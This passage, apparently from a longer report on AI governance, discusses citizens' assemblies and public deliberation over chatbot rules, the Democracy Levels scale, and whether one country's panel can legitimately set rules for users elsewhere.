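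A broader argument is that ordinary people should help decide what AI is for. On Lawfare's podcast *Scaling Laws* (2026), Landemore discussed why elected officials, technical experts and AI companies should not decide this alone, and proposed global public consultation and deliberation. Opinion polls are a cheaper way to find out what people want, but Frazier (2026) notes in *Citizens’ Assemblies in AI Governance*, an interview with Tang, that they give only a rough idea of how people would judge different proposals for regulation.

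Whether outsiders should trust an assembly depends partly on how much power it has. Ovadya, Redman and colleagues (2025), in *Democratic AI is Possible*, offer a scale for this, which they call the Democracy Levels:

| Level | What the democratic process does |
|---|---|
| 0 | Nothing, since the company or government decides alone |
| 1 | Gives advice, which the company or government interprets as it likes |
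| 2 | Writes rules that take effect unless the company or government changes or vetoes them in a way set out beforehand |
| 3 | Makes binding decisions |
| 4 | Makes binding decisions and starts automatically when some condition is met |
| 5 | Also decides when and how to use such processes |

The exercise by Huang and colleagues was arguably at level 1, because it informed the development of a model. Ovadya and colleagues report that Anthropic also used one clause from the exercise to train a model it released.

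Facebook's system came close to level 4 on paper, since enough comments automatically triggered a vote that could bind the company, but turnout was so low that every vote was only advisory. A high level therefore achieves little unless the framework's other conditions are also met. Some of these concern the quality of the process, such as whether participants are representative and well informed, and others concern whether the company can commit itself to the result. A final group, which the researchers call "trust", requires that the public knows about the process, sees it as legitimate and is willing to take part, and that there are ways to hold those in charge accountable.

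Ovadya and colleagues treat legitimacy as both a possible result of democratic processes and a condition for their success. Both can be true, because a process that people trust may earn more trust when it goes well. But a company that starts out distrusted can't expect people to accept its first panel just because the panel has real power.

### Can one country's panel speak for another's users?

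The exercise by Huang and colleagues involved only Americans, although people in many countries use chatbots. In the South Korean, Irish and Northern Irish research, people judged panels from their own country. The results therefore don't show how someone in Nigeria would react to learning that 1,000 Americans had helped decide what a chatbot may tell them about sex or religion.

The findings from Northern Ireland suggest two possible answers. The Nigerian user might see the Americans as ordinary people and still prefer them to the company's executives. But unionists and nationalists each thought it especially important to include their own side because the panel was discussing their constitutional future. Nationality may matter to chatbot users in the same way on questions where countries differ.

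Panels in different places also reach different conclusions. In Meta's first forum on AI, discussion made Americans somewhat more willing to let people secretly use a chatbot for help with their relationships, but it made Spaniards less willing. If each country's panel set its own rules, a company would have to decide which rules apply to a Spaniard living in the United States, or to a message sent between the two countries.

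A global assembly would avoid that problem, but it would represent each country thinly. With 1,000 members allocated by population, it would have about one for every eight million people. South Korea would have six or seven members, and Ireland might well have none. Irish users looking for someone like themselves would then need to find a member who shared something else with them, such as being a parent, a nurse or a Catholic.
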